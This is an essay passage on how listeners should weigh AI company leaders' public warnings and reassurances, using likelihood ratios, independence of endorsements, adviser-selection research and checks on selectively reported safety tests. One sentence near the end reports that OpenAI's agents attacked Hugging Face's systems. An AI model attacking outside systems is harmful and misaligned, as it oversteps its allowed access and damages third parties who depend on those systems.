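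The text of SB 1047 suggests that OpenAI was serving its own interest when it opposed the bill, since the bill would have let California sue the company. People who said the bill would protect the largest AI companies from competition can't consistently dismiss OpenAI's objections as selfish. If they were right, OpenAI was arguing against its own interest, and its objections deserved a good deal of weight. It is easier to judge whether a company's statement is self-interested when the statement is about a particular law, because anyone can read the law to see how it would affect the company.

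The last column assumes that Amodei's call was equally likely to help or hurt Anthropic. Averaging the numbers in brackets gives 0.6 and 0.35, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, which raises the estimate to 30 percent. This is lower than 37.5 percent, the average of the previous two columns, because leaders speak more often when it helps their company, so the fact that Amodei spoke raises the probability that the call helped Anthropic from 50 to 80 percent. A listener who is unsure about a leader's motives should therefore end up closer to the skeptical answer, though still above the prior.

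### When several leaders agree

In September 2026, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei within about a day. If four people with no stake had reached the same conclusion separately, we could multiply their likelihood ratios. Four ratios of 4 multiply to 256, which would raise a 20 percent estimate to 98 percent. If the other three had only repeated Amodei's warning, the estimate would rise to 50 percent, the same as from his warning alone.

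The truth is somewhere in between, and probably closer to the lower figure. Suppose that after Amodei spoke, each of the other three would have supported him with probability 0.95 if the danger was real and 0.85 if it wasn't, because refusing would have looked careless. Each endorsement would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.12, and all three together would raise the estimate from 50 to 58 percent. This calculation generously assumes that none of the four had a stake. Their companies also shared some interests, and all four men knew about the same attack.

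Leaders who reassure the public are not independent of one another either. Huang, Sacks and Trump all dismissed the warnings that month, but Sacks advises Trump, and all three wanted data center construction to continue.

Agreement between people with opposite interests is more informative. Huang and Amodei both say that concerns about AI safety are legitimate, and their agreement is harder to explain by what either of them sells.

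Lawmakers don't always get better advice by inviting more people. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) studied this problem in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, where a leader can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less biased one who may know less or repeat what others know, or both. The leader is sometimes better off excluding the less biased adviser, because his presence would make the better-informed one less truthful. A committee that hears from both a chief executive and a professor may have to consider how each will change what the other says.

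### Arguments and test results

Listeners have less need to work out a leader's motives when they can check his reasons. Amodei's case for export controls rests on figures for how fast costs fall and spending rises, so an economist who distrusts him can look for better figures and repeat the calculation. Nobody can do this when a leader gives a p(doom) without the reasoning behind it.

Once other people can confirm a test result or an incident, a company's profit from talking about it doesn't make it less credible. Hugging Face, for example, could examine its own systems after OpenAI's agents attacked them, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI's account.

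A company can mislead readers without publishing anything false, for example by running 50 safety tests and reporting only the best five. Readers can apply Milgrom's rule and assume that the other 45 results were no better than the worst of the five, but only if they know how many tests the company ran. Outside evaluators with the access that Amodei proposed could find out. Kesselheim and his colleagues recommended similar checks for company-funded drug trials, including public research plans and independent review of the results. The Incidental Economist would apply the same rules to all trials, because publicly funded researchers can be biased too.

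Leaders also select their arguments, and few listeners have time to find the ones a speaker left out. A speaker's rivals have a good reason to look for them. Amodei argues for slowing down and Huang argues against it, so each would benefit from finding an error in the other's case. A public debate in which they had to answer each other's arguments would therefore be more useful than separate interviews about each other's motives.
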